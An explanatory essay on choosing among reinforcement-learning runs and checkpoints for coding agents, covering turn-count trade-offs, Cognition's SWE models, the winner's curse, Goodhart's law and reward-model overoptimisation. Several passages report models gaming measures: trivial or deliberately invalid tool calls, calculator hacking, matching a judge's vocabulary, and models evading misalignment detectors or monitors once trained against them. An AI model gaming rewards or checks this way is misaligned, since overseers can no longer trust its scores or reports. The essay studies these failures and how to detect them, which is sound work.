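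Dividing each column by its standard deviation and adding the results with equal weight also sets a trade-off between points and turns, but that trade-off depends on which runs are in the table. With all six runs, one turn counts as much as 0.48 points. Without run F, it counts as much as 0.26 points, although an extra turn is no less of a drawback than before.

The fourth rule keeps every run that no other run beats on both columns, a set known as the Pareto frontier. It removes only run E, because runs C and D both have a higher reward and fewer turns. Run F stays, even though it fails most tasks, because no other run is as short. The rule becomes less useful with each added measure. Among eight runs whose measures are unrelated, it keeps about 2.7 on average with two measures and 5.8 with four, such as reward, turn count, tokens per turn and tool-call success.

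A developer could combine these rules by first rejecting runs with obvious faults, such as a high share of timeouts or a tendency to stop after three turns, and then breaking ties by cost. If run F is the only faulty one, the developer would keep run C. This method also doesn't require guessing how turn count relates to quality among runs without such faults.

### Cognition's choice of SWE-1.6

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin and the code editor Windsurf, has described a choice close to the tie-breaking rule. In March 2026 it gave some users early access to SWE-1.6 Preview, a checkpoint from a training run still in progress. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the checkpoint scored 11% higher on SWE-Bench Pro than the company's previous model, SWE-1.5, which was built from the same pre-trained model.

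It was also more annoying to use. The company's staff found that it overthought problems, checked its work excessively and took many turns. It made tool calls one after another when it could have made them in parallel. It also learned to search code with terminal commands instead of the search tools provided. Baronio and colleagues explain that commands are more expressive and let the model finish faster, but a Windsurf user had to approve a command every 10 to 20 seconds.

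The same post describes longer work as progress on hard problems, where the model had learned to think harder and "iterate for more turns". A mean over all tasks would combine the useful turns on hard tasks with the wasted ones on easy tasks. To separate them, a developer would have to group tasks by difficulty and compare turn counts within each group, using the starting model's success rate to set the groups so that they stay the same across runs.

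Cognition then trained the model again from the same pre-trained starting point, aiming to improve user experience as well as ability. *Introducing SWE 1.6* (Choudhury, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the improvement to a length penalty, which lowers the reward for unnecessarily long rollouts. Responses grew much more slowly during training than before. In an ablation (a comparison that changes one part of the training), the solve rate stayed similar while the number of model turns stayed flat. The new model looped far less than the Preview and made more parallel calls. Their benchmark scores were comparable, so Cognition released the new model for its behaviour.

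The ablation is more informative than a correlation between turns and success, because the experimenters changed the training pressure on length and measured the effect on both. If the solve rate really stayed the same, most of the extra turns in the unpenalised run did not help solve those tasks. However, the penalised run could have solved fewer of the hardest tasks and more of the easy ones, leaving the average unchanged.

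These are a company's claims about its own product, and the posts omit many of the details needed to check them. Choudhury and colleagues do not give the penalty's formula or size, the number of training runs behind the ablation, or how close two scores must be for them to call them "comparable" or "similar". They report no measurement of user satisfaction, so the only evidence that the experience improved is the developers' own judgement and counts of behaviours they had already decided were bad. The penalty also trained the model to be shorter, which is different from choosing the shorter of two runs.

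### Later models and their step counts

Cognition published actual step counts with a later model, SWE-2. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) compares it with the preceding model, SWE-1.7, on 100 coding tasks with three attempts per task. SWE-2 has several effort levels, which let the user choose how much work it does.

| Model | Mean steps per attempt |
|---|---|
| SWE-1.7 | 127 |
| SWE-2, medium effort | 53 |
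| SWE-2, high effort | 80 |
| SWE-2, max effort | 98 |

At medium effort, SWE-2 scored higher than SWE-1.7 while taking 58% fewer turns and costing 81% less. The average turn therefore cost about 54% less, which could be due to shorter messages, shorter histories to process or lower prices.

SWE-2 at medium effort also made its first real edit after a median of 18 steps, against 48 for SWE-1.7. It explored less mainly because its attempts were shorter overall. The first edit came after roughly 34% of the average number of steps for SWE-2 and 38% for SWE-1.7. Among the 19 agents that Mehtiyev and Assunção studied, those that edited later solved more tasks, so a developer following that pattern would have preferred SWE-1.7, despite the small difference relative to attempt length.

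The comparison can't show that training caused the fall in steps, because the two models had different starting points. SWE-1.7 was trained from Kimi K2.7 (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026, *SWE-1.7*), while SWE-2 was trained from Kimi K3, a newer model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Before any training by Cognition, Kimi K3 scored 44.2% on these tasks, above SWE-1.7's 42.0%. Kimi K3's step count would show how much of the reduction came from the new starting model, but the comparison gives step counts only for Cognition's models. The benchmark is also Cognition's own, as *Introducing FrontierCode* explains, although that doesn't bias the step counts in any obvious direction.

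SWE-2's reward is a weighted score of the kind in the invented table. A rollout at effort level $e$ receives

$$R = S - \lambda_e C$$

where $S$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $C$ is the rollout's cost and $\lambda_e$ is the price for that effort level. Cognition set each price to the local slope of the starting model's Pareto frontier. Runs C and D in the invented table show what this means. Moving from D to C buys four points of reward for eight turns, a slope of 0.5. At a price of 0.5, the two runs have the same score, so the penalty doesn't push the model towards either. A higher price would favour D, and a lower one C. By offering several effort levels, Cognition also leaves part of the choice between cost and performance to the user.

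Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) reports that swings in rollout length had often destabilised the company's earlier training, and that reducing them allowed much longer runs. If length swings during a run, two checkpoints saved a few steps apart can have quite different turn counts. A tie-break by turn count would then partly reflect when each checkpoint was saved.

### When a measure adds information

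Turn count is useful as evidence of quality, rather than as a measure of resource use, only if it contains information about the target that reward doesn't.

Suppose that across many runs, reward correlates 0.6 with the target and a behavioural measure correlates 0.3. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be these two correlations, and $r_{12}$ the correlation between reward and the measure. The best weighted sum of the two has a correlation $\rho$ with the target, given by

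$$\rho^2 = \frac{r_1^2 + r_2^2 - 2\,r_1 r_2 r_{12}}{1 - r_{12}^2}$$

In the table below, the weights apply after dividing reward and the measure by their standard deviations.

| Correlation between reward and measure | Best weight on reward | Best weight on measure | Combined correlation with target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.67 |

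If reward and the measure are independent, adding the measure raises the correlation with the target from 0.60 to 0.67. If they correlate at 0.5, the measure adds nothing, because its whole association with the target comes from what it shares with reward. In general, the measure adds nothing when $r_2 = r_1 r_{12}$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the correlations of reward and the measure with the target, and $r_{12}$ is their correlation with each other.

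In the last row, runs with a higher value of the measure tend to do better on the target, but the best rule gives the measure a negative weight. This could happen with response length if the grader favours long answers. Runs with longer responses might be slightly better on average, but much of their reward is for length, so subtracting some length gives a better estimate of how they do on the target. A developer who looked only at the positive correlation of 0.3 would wrongly give the measure a positive weight.

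Even in the favourable case, adding the behaviour measure to reward brings only a modest gain. If a developer picks the highest-scoring of eight runs, using a score that has a correlation of $\rho$ with the target, the chosen run is on average about $1.42\rho$ standard deviations better than the mean run, assuming normal distributions. That is 0.85 standard deviations for reward alone and 0.95 for reward and behaviour combined. If the runs' true performance has a standard deviation of two points, adding the behaviour measure improves the chosen run by about 0.2 points on average.

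This assumes that the developer knows the right weights. An observed correlation of 0.3 across ten runs has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.41 to 0.78, so the developer could not tell from ten runs whether the relationship is positive or negative. A badly chosen weight can easily lose more than 0.2 points.

Adding evaluation tasks is often more useful than adding a behavioural measure. If reward correlates only 0.6 with the target because the test is noisy, doubling the number of tasks would raise the correlation to 0.73, more than the independent measure achieved. If the correlation is low because the grader rewards the wrong thing, extra tasks with the same grader do much less, and a behavioural measure that exposes the fault could be very useful. It therefore helps to find out why reward and the target disagree before looking for a measure to add.

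### The winner's curse

The highest-scoring of several runs is likely to be worse than its score suggests, as is the best of many checkpoints. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. If eight runs are equally good and their scores differ only by independent, normally distributed noise, the highest score will be, on average, about 1.4 standard deviations above their true level. On 500 tasks with a success rate near 50%, the standard deviation is about 2.2 percentage points, so the highest-scoring run would appear about 3.2 points better than it is.

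Real runs do differ, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. With a true standard deviation of $\sigma_T$ between runs and noise of $\sigma_E$, the expected share is

$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

If true differences between runs and measurement noise each have a standard deviation of two points, the top-scoring run of eight will score about four points above average but be only about two points better. It is still the right run to pick if there is no other information. But it would be a mistake to report a four-point improvement, or to give up something valuable, such as a run with half as many turns, for a lead that is about half noise.

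To find out which configuration is better, a developer has to include variation between training seeds in the noise estimate. The scores of the three near-identical OpenThoughts-Agent runs differed by up to two points, and a larger test set would not remove that variation. A model that came out well because of a lucky seed is still a good model, so a developer choosing between finished models can ignore seed variation.

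A developer who tries several limits, tie margins and weights is more likely to pick a run that looks good by chance, and should measure the chosen run again on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

### Checkpoint-selection protocols

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* shows how much the method of choosing a checkpoint can affect published results. It compares ways of deciding where to branch partly written solutions during training, across 24 combinations of model, domain and method. The software tested the model every 20 steps, and the main results give each combination's score at its best checkpoint, chosen using the same benchmarks as the reported score.

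Choosing the best checkpoint separately for each benchmark raised the averages by another 0.52 points. Those scores could come from three different checkpoints, so a single model might not achieve them all.

Luck could explain much of the nearly two-point gap between the best checkpoint and the one at a fixed training budget. By a rough calculation from the benchmark sizes, randomly sampling answers adds at most about one point of noise to each average. The best of twenty equally good checkpoints would then appear up to about 1.9 points better than it is. But some of the gap may be real, because a model can get worse after its peak, in which case stopping early gives a better model.

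On mathematics with the OLMo-3-7B model, the paper's two methods scored 23.3% and 22.2% at their best checkpoints, but both scored 21.2% at the fixed budget, so whether a developer would have seen a winner depended on the rule for choosing checkpoints. The main conclusion depended less on that rule, since one of the paper's methods had the highest mathematics average for all three models under every rule.

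A longer run also has more chances to reach a high score. On programming with the same model, the best method led by 3.4 points when the cap was 520 steps, and by 1.6 when the comparison stopped at 440, the most steps all four methods had completed. The extra training may have produced a real improvement, but the developer can't tell from the maximum score alone. In the OLMo mathematics runs, the software saved no checkpoints, so the best-scoring models were lost and only their log entries remain.

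*PragReST* chooses its checkpoint on a fixed set of new questions but reports results on different benchmarks, so any luck in the choice doesn't directly inflate the reported scores. Every checkpoint is also tested on the same questions, so differences in question difficulty don't affect the comparison.

The same language-model judge supplies the training reward and scores the checkpoints. On 100 examples that people reviewed, it agreed with their consensus 80% of the time. If a checkpoint wins by exploiting the judge's mistakes, the separate benchmarks show the drop in performance only after the checkpoint has been chosen. Having people grade a sample of answers from the top few checkpoints would catch some of these cases earlier.

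Small validation sets also make checkpoints hard to compare. PragReST held out 57 examples for the imitation training that precedes reinforcement learning. An 80% success rate measured on 57 examples has a standard error of about five percentage points, which is too large to separate most neighbouring checkpoints. A developer with so little data may do better to fix the stopping point in advance, or average the scores of adjacent checkpoints, than to choose the checkpoint with the highest score.

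### Predicting the end of a run from its reward curve

A developer can also try to choose between runs before they finish, by extrapolating their early reward curves. This approach needs no behavioural measure. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted S-shaped curves to validation performance in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). Their curve has the form

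$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

where $C$ is the compute spent so far, $R_0$ is the starting performance and $A$ is the ceiling that the run approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the run has covered half the distance to the ceiling, and $B$ controls how steeply it rises.

The run with the higher ceiling may not be the faster one. In this invented example, both runs start at 0.20 and have $B = 1$. Run G has a ceiling of 0.60 and reaches its midpoint after 2,000 GPU-hours, while run H has a ceiling of 0.70 and reaches its midpoint after 6,000.

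| GPU-hours (invented) | Run G | Run H |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 4,000 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 14,000 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 100,000 | 0.59 | 0.67 |

A developer who stopped the run that was behind at 4,000 GPU-hours would discard the one that eventually does better. Khatri and colleagues found that some choices in the training recipe change the best performance a run can reach, while many others, including how the loss is averaged over tokens, mainly change how quickly it gets there. They combined their preferred choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and successfully predicted the performance of a single 100,000 GPU-hour run.

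The prediction must be based on enough of the curve. Suppose another run has a ceiling of 0.45 and reaches its midpoint after 3,000 GPU-hours. After 1,000 GPU-hours, it would be less than one point behind run H, although their ceilings are 25 points apart. Ordinary evaluation noise would hide a gap that small.

Extrapolation also assumes that training stays stable. A curve of this form can only rise towards its ceiling, so a fit to the first 35 steps of the pymethods2test run would have predicted a plateau near 0.5 and missed the collapse. The curve also cannot represent warning signs such as timeouts.

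Extrapolating a reward curve cannot correct a mismatch between reward and the target. Accurate forecasts of the OpenThoughts-Agent runs' training rewards would still have ranked the best run poorly. Extrapolation compares runs more fairly when they all face the same held-out tasks, but a developer would still want to watch for timeouts and other signs of failure as a run continues, because these can show that the forecast no longer applies.

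## Selecting on a measure compared with rewarding it

A developer who wants fewer turns can train several runs and keep the one that takes the fewest, or can add a penalty on turns to the reward. Keeping the best run only selects among models trained without that penalty, whereas adding the penalty makes every update favor whatever lowers the count, including changes the developer would not want. How much this difference matters depends on why measures stop tracking the target when they are optimized.

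### Four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | A high score partly reflects favourable noise | The run with the best tool-call success was tested on a day when the search service rarely failed |
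| Extremal | The measure leaves the range in which it tracked the target | Among runs of 20 to 40 turns the shorter ones are better, but a run of 2 turns has given up on its tools |
| Causal | Acting on the measure breaks its link with the target | Models that check their work write more per turn, but a reward for length adds words without adding checks |
| Adversarial | An agent with a different goal manipulates the measure | Under a reward for successful calls, a model makes trivial calls that can't fail |

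Regressional and extremal Goodhart can arise from selection alone, which Manheim and Garrabrant model as accepting every state whose score is at least a threshold $c$. The behavioural limits described earlier work the same way. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates regressional Goodhart with a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. It considers this the easiest variant to handle, since a selector who knows how noisy the measure is can discount the score, as with the winner's curse. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply where nobody has data.

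The causal variant of Goodhart's law requires an intervention, and the adversarial variant requires a second agent. Keeping one finished run and deleting the others involves neither, unless the models anticipate the selection. Adding the measure to the reward can introduce both. Manheim and Garrabrant call the result of a badly chosen incentive a cobra effect, after a supposed episode in colonial India in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. Composer's deliberately invalid tool calls were similar, although a training update can reinforce such behaviour without the model having a goal of its own.

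### Why the target rises and then falls

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes overoptimisation as optimising a proxy in a way that "causes the true objective to get better, then get worse". The standard measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every stage, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its scores the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on 90% of those labels, and optimised language models against the smaller ones. They could then plot the gold reward as well as the smaller models' scores.

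They optimised the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-$n$ selection, the model writes $n$ answers and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score, leaving the model unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the proxy score is the reward used to update the model's weights.

To measure how far each method had moved from the starting model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer that the optimised system produces, take the logarithm of how many times more probable it is than under the starting model, then average over answers. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If every answer became twice as probable, the divergence would be about 0.69 nats. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, the gold reward followed

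$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold reward over the starting model, $\alpha$ sets how quickly the target improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and the second at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The second formula can't hold very close to the starting point, because its slope there is infinite.

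With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the best-of-$n$ formula gives a gain of 0.80 for keeping the best of 8 answers, 1.00 for the best of about 150, and only 0.66 for the best of 60,000. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula from data with at most 1,000 answers and then tested it with up to 60,000, so its fit beyond 1,000 was a real prediction.

Noise alone would not produce the fall. If the proxy equals the target plus independent, normally distributed noise, the target still rises whenever the proxy does, by a fixed fraction of the increase. That fraction is the same ratio of variances as in the winner's curse. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the reward model's training data, so the reward model gives longer answers higher scores, and optimisation then produces answers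 longer than any in the data.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of optimising a measure too far depends on the tails of the gap between the measure and the goal. In the paper's weak form of the law, optimising too far is useless for the goal, while in the strong form it is harmful. Long tails, where very large errors are rare but not negligible, favour the strong form. Tool-call success could easily have such a tail if a few runs reach 100% through trivial calls.

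These experiments don't show that selection is inherently safer than training. Reinforcement learning moved much further in KL divergence for the same effect, but when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked similar, and reinforcement learning peaked slightly higher. Selection is gentler in practice largely because its divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$, so each further increase takes several times as many candidates. The experiments also used single answers and learned reward models, so the coefficients would differ for agents and turn counts, and the curves might too.

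### Selecting among runs

For best-of-$n$, the divergence is at most

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

a bound that Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, credits to Beirami and colleagues. For $n = 8$ it is 1.20 nats.

When a developer picks one of eight runs, this figure describes a shift in the distribution over runs, not over outputs. Selection doesn't change what the chosen model writes. It can make any kind of run at most eight times as common among chosen runs as among all runs. If 1% of runs inflate their tool-call success by making trivial calls, the best of eight will be one of them at most 7.7% of the time. Rewarding the measure has no such limit, because each update builds on the last. In the arithmetic experiment with hints, 100 updates made some models follow almost every wrong hint.

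Selection can also accumulate over repeated rounds. Suppose a developer trains eight runs, keeps the one with the fewest turns, and starts the next eight from it, for four rounds in total. This uses 32 runs but selects for low turn count much more strongly than choosing once among 32.

| Selection for fewest turns (invented) | Runs trained | Divergence | Mean turns of the final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
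| Best of 8, once | 8 | 1.20 nats | 23 |
| Best of 32, once | 32 | 2.50 nats | 20 |
| Best of 8, four rounds | 32 | 4.82 nats | 2 |

The last column assumes that runs average 30 turns at the start, that their standard deviation is 5 turns in every round, and that each new group is centred on the previous winner. The divergence for four rounds covers the whole sequence of choices. Real runs would inherit less of the winner's turn count, but the average would still move in the same direction. Four moderate choices can move the measure far outside the range in which anyone checked it. Manheim and Garrabrant mention evolutionary selection, where each generation comes from the survivors of the last, as an important case of this kind of pressure.

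### Overoptimisation by selection alone

Wahi gives a small example in which selection overoptimises without changing any weights. It has five possible outputs and can be calculated exactly.

| Output | Share before selection | True reward | Score used for selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

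The score ranks the three common outputs correctly and overrates the two rare ones. Drawing several outputs and keeping the highest-scoring one gives the following averages, calculated from these figures.

| Number drawn | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 32 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| 128 | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Eight draws is the best number here. Output e appears in only 4% of groups of eight but in 47% of groups of 128, and it is selected whenever it appears. With 128 draws, the result is worse than with no selection.

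Wahi's example is about outputs, but the arithmetic would be the same for five kinds of run. A correlation measured on a handful of runs can mislead because ten runs would include none of kind e about 95% of the time.

The shape of the curve depends on which outputs the measure scores wrongly. Wahi also tries a score that is too high for output a, which is both the most common output and the worst. Selection then does harm from the start, and keeping the higher-scoring of two draws lowers the true reward from 0.31 to 0.18. If the score were the true reward plus a constant, selection could never do harm, however far the scores were from the true rewards. A developer who knows only that a measure is imperfect therefore can't tell how many candidates are safe to compare.

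### Why correlation does not settle the gain

Two measures can have the same correlation with the target and still differ in how much selection on them achieves. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, derive an approximation for light optimisation. With $D$ as the KL divergence itself, the gain in human-rated quality is about

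$$A\sqrt{D} + B D, \qquad A = \sqrt{2}\; r\, \sigma_J$$

where $r$ is the correlation between proxy and human ratings, and $\sigma_J$ is the standard deviation of the human ratings. The correlation therefore fixes the first term. The second depends on the shape of the relationship, especially on how good the items with high proxy scores really are. If quality levels off or drops among those items, $B$ tends to be negative.

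Suppose two measures each correlate 0.5 with a target whose standard deviation is 1, so $A$ is 0.71 for both. At a divergence of 0.10, the expected gain is 0.27 for the measure with a $B$ of +0.5 and 0.17 for the measure with a $B$ of −0.5.

Choi and colleagues tested the formula on texts that several people had already rated, including summaries, translations and stories. They estimated $A$ and $B$ from 30% of the items and predicted how average quality would change if the remaining items were reweighted towards high proxy scores. Including $B$ reduced the prediction error by 6% to 34%, depending on the dataset, although the smallest reduction could be due to chance. In a separate test, they did actual training and used a second reward model instead of people to judge the results. The gain was about half what ideal reweighting would have achieved at the same divergence.

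The formula would be hard to use for choosing runs. Choi and colleagues checked it only up to a divergence of 0.10. Keeping the better of two candidates already produces about 0.19, and keeping the best of eight produces twelve times the largest divergence they checked. Their illustration also assumes 300 rated items, which here would mean 300 finished runs. The warning still applies to runs, however, because a run-level correlation describes the average run, while selection picks from the extremes.

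### Validating against a detector and training against it

AI safety researchers debate the same choice for detectors of misalignment (a model having goals that its developers did not intend). In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, MacDermott (2025) supposes that 10% of training attempts produce an aligned model, and that a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If developers train without the test, discard any model that fails it and try again with another idea, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

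If they instead penalise failing the test during training, MacDermott expects the chance to fall back to about 10%. He assumes that a misaligned model that fails the test has nearly the same weights as a misaligned model that passes, so training would mostly turn failing misaligned models into passing ones. He compares this to trying to give money to a French speaker. Asking strangers to translate a sentence will probably find one, but a poster announcing the sentence and the prize will attract people who look up the translation.

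For a behavioural measure, suppose that 30% of runs are good, and that the measure passes 90% of good runs and 40% of bad ones. The chance that a passing run is good is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.4} = \frac{0.27}{0.55} \approx 49\%$$

If the developer rewards the measure and bad runs learn to pass 90% of the time, the chance that a passing run is good becomes 0.27/0.90, or 30%, so passing no longer provides any information about whether a run is good.

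The first calculation follows from the assumptions, but the second depends on what training does, as MacDermott acknowledges. The second is plausible for tool-call success, since a model can raise its success rate just by dropping its riskiest calls. It would be less plausible for a measure that a bad run could improve only by getting better at the task.

A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that training on a measure can also change how many runs are good. Applied to runs, its argument uses Bayes' rule in the form

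$$\text{odds}(\text{good} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{good})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{bad})} \times \text{odds}(\text{good})$$

Rewarding the measure usually lowers the first factor, from 2.25 to 1 in the example, but it can raise the second. Rewarding the measure would still be better than selecting on it if it raised the share of good runs from 30% to more than 49%. If bad runs learned to pass only 70% of the time, a share of 43% would be enough.

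This could happen early in training, when a model's calls fail because it hasn't learned the format. A reward for valid calls then teaches something the model needs for every task. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues more generally that training against proxies for desired behaviour can help to produce it. The reply also points out that waiting for a run to pass costs money. With the numbers above, a developer needs 1.8 runs on average to get one that passes, or 1.1 after training on the measure, and may not be able to afford many failures.

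Neither side shows that its policy is always best, and the reply rejects both extremes. They disagree mostly about how easily training can improve a particular measure without improving anything else. The objection to rewarding turn count is much weaker if the developer wants fewer turns to save money, though the model may still use fewer turns by doing worse work.

### Where selection loses its advantage

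MacDermott's developer accepts the first model that passes, but people choosing among runs more often keep the one with the highest score. Suppose that, in the example, 1% of all runs are bad ones that exploit the measure and always score highest. With a pass mark, these make up about 2% of passing runs, however many runs the developer tries. If the developer instead keeps the highest-scoring run, the chance of choosing a bad one rises with the number of runs, from 8% among 8 runs to 28% among 32 and 63% among 100. MacDermott also notes that real validation uses earlier scores to decide what to try next. He thinks it is still much closer to random search than to gradient descent, and that overfitting to validation data is a smaller problem in practice.

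Reusing earlier scores in this way can gradually turn selection into training. A developer who sees a low tool-call success rate may change the prompt, filter the training data or remove an unreliable tool, and keep whichever change raises the rate. The configuration then depends on the measure, even though the measure is not in the reward. If this process raises the share of bad runs that pass from 40% to 65%, the chance that a passing run is good falls from 49% to 37%. In a real case described by Wahi, a revised prompt raised the share of answers whose reasoning satisfied an AI judge from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at finding defects.

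The reward may also act on a measure indirectly. For example, if rollouts that reach a turn or time limit before finishing earn nothing, turn count affects the reward even if the developer never included it as a term, so it is not really a held-out measure.

The most serious difficulty is that runs may share faults. The 49% figure depends on each run having an independent 30% chance of being good. But runs in one project usually start from the same model and use the same grader, so they may all be good or all be bad. If there is a 30% chance that they are all good, and otherwise they are all bad, repeating the training until a run passes leaves the chance of choosing a good run at 30%, because one will eventually pass in either case.

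| Run that passes | Chance it is good if runs are independent | Chance it is good if all runs share their quality |
|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 49% |
| Second, after one failure | 49% | 14% |
| Third, after two failures | 49% | 3% |

In the shared case, each failure is evidence against the whole project. A commenter on MacDermott's post made the same point about alignment ideas, and the reply argues that a developer should use failures to learn which ideas are bad instead of simply trying another. Real projects probably lie between the two columns, but a developer who reports only the run that passed leaves out the information needed to tell where.

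### Safeguards and their costs

The simplest protection is to keep at least one measure out of both the reward and the selection rule, and to look at it only after choosing a run. For example, a developer who chose a run by its tool-call success could then have people grade a sample of its calls for usefulness. The drawback is that the developer can't use the held-out measure to make a better choice. The method also works only once, because a developer who rejects the run based on that measure and tries again has started selecting on it.

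Requiring a run to pass several measures helps if the measures' errors are unrelated. With the pass rates used above, requiring a run to pass two independent measures would raise the chance that a passing run is good from 49% to 68%. The developer would need 2.8 runs on average to find one that passes both. If the bad runs that pass one measure also pass the other, requiring both doesn't improve the selection.

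Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models from different random seeds. They scored each answer by the lowest of the five scores, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Neither method led to overoptimisation in best-of-$n$ selection, even when choosing among 12,500 answers. A plain average did lead to it when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, both methods reduced overoptimisation, but removing it also required a small penalty on KL divergence. With a single reward model, the KL penalty had to be 20 times larger, and performance was worse.

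The five models in that experiment learned from the same data, so the method may not correct a mistake they all learned from it. The equivalent for runs would be to rank each run by its worst result on several measures. Coste and colleagues warn that taking the lowest score can be too conservative, and here it can reject a good run that has one odd but harmless habit.

Limiting optimization pressure takes less work. The developer can compare fewer runs, accept any run that meets a pass mark instead of choosing the highest score, or stop training sooner, but may miss a better run. To find the best stopping point, the developer needs some independent evidence about the target because, as Wahi points out, the target can start to fall while the proxy is still rising.

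Reading transcripts can reveal faults that nobody thought to count, but rare ones take a lot of reading. Someone has to read about 300 transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 1% of rollouts. At three minutes each, that takes 15 hours. At the rate OpenAI found for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, it would take about 8,500 transcripts and over 400 hours, so a model needs to do the first pass. Reading the highest-scoring rollouts first is more efficient because exploits of the measure should be more common there, but a random sample is still necessary to estimate how common they are overall.

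Wahi suggests planting canaries, which are test items that an honest attempt should fail. One kind has a deliberately wrong reference answer, so a model that gives that answer may have had access to the reference answers. For tool use, a developer could include a task whose only relevant tool is switched off and see whether the model claims to have used it. Canaries take effort to write and can give false alarms. The developer also has to exclude them from the ordinary success rate, because including them would distort it.

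Evaluating the model on new tasks with a new grader is the most general check. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests for the finished system. As with checkpoint selection, new tasks scored by the old grader won't expose a trick that exploits a flaw in that grader. A new grader can expose the trick, but using it only on the old tasks won't show whether the model does well on others.

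Gao and colleagues calculate that replacing the proxy reward model with a newly trained one in each of $k$ rounds during training would also add $\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d \log k$ to the final gold reward. They derived this from their formula, assuming that the coefficients stay the same in every round, and did not test it. Each replacement would require new human labels and would not reduce the part of the error that comes from ordinary noise.

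Once an evaluation set's results influence which run a developer keeps, they no longer give an unbiased estimate of that run's performance, even if the developer sees only an average. A developer with 500 tasks could use 250 to choose a run and save the other 250 for a single final test. Near a 50% success rate, this raises the standard error of the scores used for choosing from 2.2 to 3.2 percentage points. The developer therefore chooses somewhat less reliably, but the final test gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen run's success rate.
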